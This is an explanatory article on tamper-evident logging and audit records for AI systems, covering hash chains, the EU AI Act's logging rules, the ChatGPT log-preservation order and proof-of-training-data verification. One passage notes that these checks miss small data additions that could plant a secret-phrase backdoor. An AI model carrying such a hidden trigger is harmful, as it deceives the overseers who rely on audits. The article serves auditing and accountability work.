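A log's operator can also give entries false times. Timestamping services like those C2PA relies on can help, but a dishonest service could sign a false time. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed making this harder by linking each customer's certificate to the previous one.

Suppose a service issues certificates to Ann, Ben and Carla on Monday, in that order. Ben's contains a hash that depends on Ann's, and Carla's contains one that depends on Ben's. On Friday someone bribes the service to backdate a document to a moment between Ann's and Ben's. The new certificate doesn't fit, because Ben already has a certificate that links directly to Ann's. The service would have to replace Ben's and every certificate after it, including copies that other people hold.

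Publishing a hash in a newspaper gives the chain a date that many people can check. Surety, a company that grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work, began doing this every week in *The New York Times* in 1995.

A timestamp shows only the latest time an entry could have been completed. To show the earliest time, the software can include something in the entry that nobody could have predicted. For example, if an entry contains Monday evening's lottery numbers and has a timestamp from Tuesday morning, it was completed between the draw and the timestamp.

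### False, missing and conflicting entries

These methods can show that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty program records a payment of €4,800 as €480, the hash chain protects the wrong amount.

Entry numbers and hashes can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Suppose the agent makes two payments, but the software logs only one. The software numbers only the entries it logs, so the numbering has no gap, and every hash matches. An auditor could find the missing payment by comparing the log with the bank's records. If the agent had instead read a confidential file on the company's own server, there might be no outside record to compare.

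An operator can also keep two logs, giving the auditor one with the €4,800 payment and the director one without it. Each log has its own root, and all its proofs are valid. To detect this, the auditor and the director have to compare roots from the same time, or get the root from a public source that shows everybody the same one. Giving each person a signed root also helps, because two conflicting signed roots prove that the operator cheated.

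### Late entries and drug records

A late entry can be honest. Suppose the company's logging server fails on Monday morning. On Tuesday an engineer writes: "Entered Tuesday, 09:30. According to the bank, the agent paid €4,800 on Monday at 10:20." The entry gives separate times for the payment and the recording, and it cites the bank as the source. It would be misleading only if the engineer put it among Monday's entries as though the software had written it then.

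The late entry can't restore what the server would have recorded, such as the text the model read. As evidence of the payment, it is about as reliable as the bank statement.

Drug manufacturers face a stricter rule. Section 211.100 of the US manufacturing regulations requires staff to document production steps as they perform them. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice has a similar rule and also requires people to sign and date any change and leave the original entry readable.

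Suppose an operator has to check and record a tank's temperature at 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00. If she writes down all three readings at 15:00, she breaks the rule even if she remembers them perfectly. An inspector cannot know whether she remembers them correctly, and by 15:00 she may know that the batch is in trouble and which readings would save it. She should still make a late note that states when she wrote it, but the original records still count as missing. The rule-maker could accept honest late notes as full compliance, but that would make it easier to invent readings.

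An AI system has less excuse for late records than a busy operator, since software can write an entry within milliseconds.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

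Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and suggests giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers so that engineers can later trace how a model was built.

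*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures come from unclear roles or poor supervision. A log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" without showing whether she had read the application or knew that the decision was hers. The paper makes a convincing case for what an investigator would want, but Article 12 is worded generally, and regulators may accept less.

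activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the people affected. If a system rejects a job applicant on 1 March and she learns of it in October, a company that kept its logs for only six months will no longer have the logs of that decision. None of the three articles requires hash chains or signatures, though the Act has a separate cybersecurity requirement.

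The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully marketed one unit can keep selling the same model under the exemption. Suppose two companies launch identical recruitment systems, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second must comply from the start. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that adds logging in 2030 will have no records of earlier decisions.

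Article 26 also lets police seek some permissions after they act. If they use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect, they must generally request authorization in advance or within 48 hours. If a judge or other authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. A reliable record of when the search began would show whether they met the deadline.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

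*The New York Times* sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, partly because it believed that ChatGPT reproduced its articles for users. The best evidence would be the chats. OpenAI kept tens of billions of them but deleted others, including those that users asked it to remove.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and received no clear answer. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete "on a going forward basis". The order applied even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

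The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the court that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the billions it had kept.

Wang was not convinced that the two groups were alike. She described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

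If the judges' suspicion is right, even a very large sample of surviving chats will be misleading. Suppose users have 100,000 chats, of which 100 reproduce news articles, and they delete 10,000 chats, including 50 of those 100. The true rate is 0.1%, but examining all 90,000 surviving chats would give a rate of only 0.056%.

### What the order could not recover

The order could stop future deletions but could not restore chats already deleted. It also could not preserve data from business customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts and answers.

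*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the news organisations accuse OpenAI of destroying about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the *Times* sued. They also point to two spikes in mass deletion, which OpenAI attributed to technical problems, and ask whether the company can restore the chats.

OpenAI did have to hand over surviving chats. Wang ordered it to produce 20 million anonymized chats from December 2022 to November 2024. These exclude deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered 88 million more, from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. The date matters because today's filtered system cannot show what users received before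 the filter existed.

Under Rule 37(e) of the US rules for civil lawsuits, if electronic evidence is lost for good because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, a judge can act to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling a jury to presume that it was unfavourable.

The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed on 9 July, asks the court to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, substantial reproduction of the news organisations' work, and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI has described its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users' privacy, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which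 covers events up to 30 October, mentions no ruling on the motion.

### The conflict with deletion promises

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company normally removes deleted chats permanently within 30 days. The policy makes an exception for legal requirements, so keeping deleted chats under a court order was consistent with its wording, though many users who pressed "delete" would still have been surprised.

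OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the accounts' users are.

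Whether OpenAI still holds a deleted chat therefore depends on when the user deleted it. Suppose an American user with a personal account deleted one chat on 1 March 2025, another on 1 June and a third on 1 October. OpenAI would normally have erased the March chat before the order, must still hold the June chat, and could erase the October chat as usual.

Companies can reduce this conflict by storing the text of a chat separately from its audit log. The log would contain only a hash, computed from the text and a long random number. If the company later deletes both the text and the number, the hash chain still works, and nobody can test guesses about the text against the hash. The remaining entry would show that a chat took place, but the company could no longer prove what the chat contained, so this method would not have helped the *Times*.

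### Records of how a developer trained a model

A log can also cover training. Earlier methods, such as tests for planted strings, look for signs of particular works in a finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, asks how a developer could instead prove which data produced a model, and calls such a method Proof-of-Training-Data.

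The developer has to prepare during training:

1. It records the training data in the order of use, the code and the settings.
2. It records the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, in a way that shows it did not pick a convenient one afterwards.
3. It saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints.
4. It commits to these records by giving hashes of them to an outsider, who learns nothing about the contents but can detect later changes.

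A verifier who receives the records later starts by comparing them with the hashes. The verifier then takes a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and checks whether the weights agree. This is reliable for the segments the verifier repeats, but expensive. If a run cost €50 million, repeating five of its 100 segments would cost about €2.5 million. If the developer falsified 20 segments, five chosen at random would include at least one of them 68% of the time. If it falsified only one, the chance would be 5%.

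Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that requires no retraining, so the verifier can apply it to every segment. A model usually predicts an example unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier measures how well neighbouring checkpoints predict the data that the developer claims to have used between them. If the developer substituted other data, the expected improvement is missing.

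In experiments with language models, the combined checks caught many kinds of attacks, including every attack known from earlier work on proving that training took place. They don't detect small additions of data, so a developer could still hide a few examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. The memory effect also weakens near the end of training. The verifier needs access to the data and the weights, which most companies would be reluctant to give.

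Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same weights, because different processors round numbers differently. A verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a cheater can exploit. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh recorded how the original run rounded its numbers. This let them exactly repeat the training of an image model and the small language model GPT-2 on different types of Nvidia processor.

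Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed the stated training steps without revealing the data or weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, produces a proof that takes 130 milliseconds to check. But generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with ten million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would need almost three years of computing, and large language models have thousands of times more weights.

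A developer that made no commitments during training can still give a verifier saved checkpoints to test. The result is weaker because the developer has had time to alter the records. If it kept no checkpoints, it would have to train a new model, whose records would describe only the new run.

Even perfect training records, like a planted mark, do not show whether the developer bought or pirated a book. To show that, the developer would also need a record of each acquisition, ideally timestamped on the day it happened.

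### Proposals from 2026

*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a ledger for licensed access to web content. An AI company asks a broker for a licence to read an article and receives a signed token. The broker records the transaction in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root, so an auditor can check that the entry is there. The company's software also reports how it uses the article, such as by citing it in an answer.

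In Aegon, the broker issues the token before the company fetches the article, so the token can't contain the article's hash. The publisher computes the hash after delivery, and the ledger stores it as a separate entry linked to the token. The company could backdate its reports, so the broker adds the time each one arrived and flags long gaps.

The broker also fetches 5% of the articles itself, to check that publishers report their hashes honestly. If it chooses at random, a publisher that misreports one article has a 5% chance of getting caught. If the publisher misreports 45 articles, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. The check works poorly for pages that change often, because the broker may receive a different version from the one the company bought.

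Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger would miss a company that fetched an article under a licence forbidding training and secretly copied the text into its training data, while reporting everything else correctly. Contracts would have to deal with that. Everyone also has to trust the broker, which issues the tokens and runs the ledger.

Aegon is an untested design. Its performance figures, such as checking 95% of tokens in under 10 milliseconds, are targets, and a prototype and measurements are still to come. The Merkle tree is the least doubtful part, since Certificate Transparency already uses one on a very large scale. Nobody has shown that publishers and AI companies would adopt the rest, or that the broker would catch many cheats.

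*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a ledger for people who help shape public AI systems, for example by labelling images or reporting harm. The ledger would link each contribution to the changes it caused, and record the terms of consent and payment. Mushkani has specified the format and checked that it is feasible, but has not yet evaluated it in use.

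The proposal draws on documents from four completed urban projects. Where these were unclear about consent, payment or influence, Mushkani marked the item "not specified" instead of guessing. A ledger introduced now could record those details for the next project, but for the old ones somebody would have to find other documents or ask the participants.
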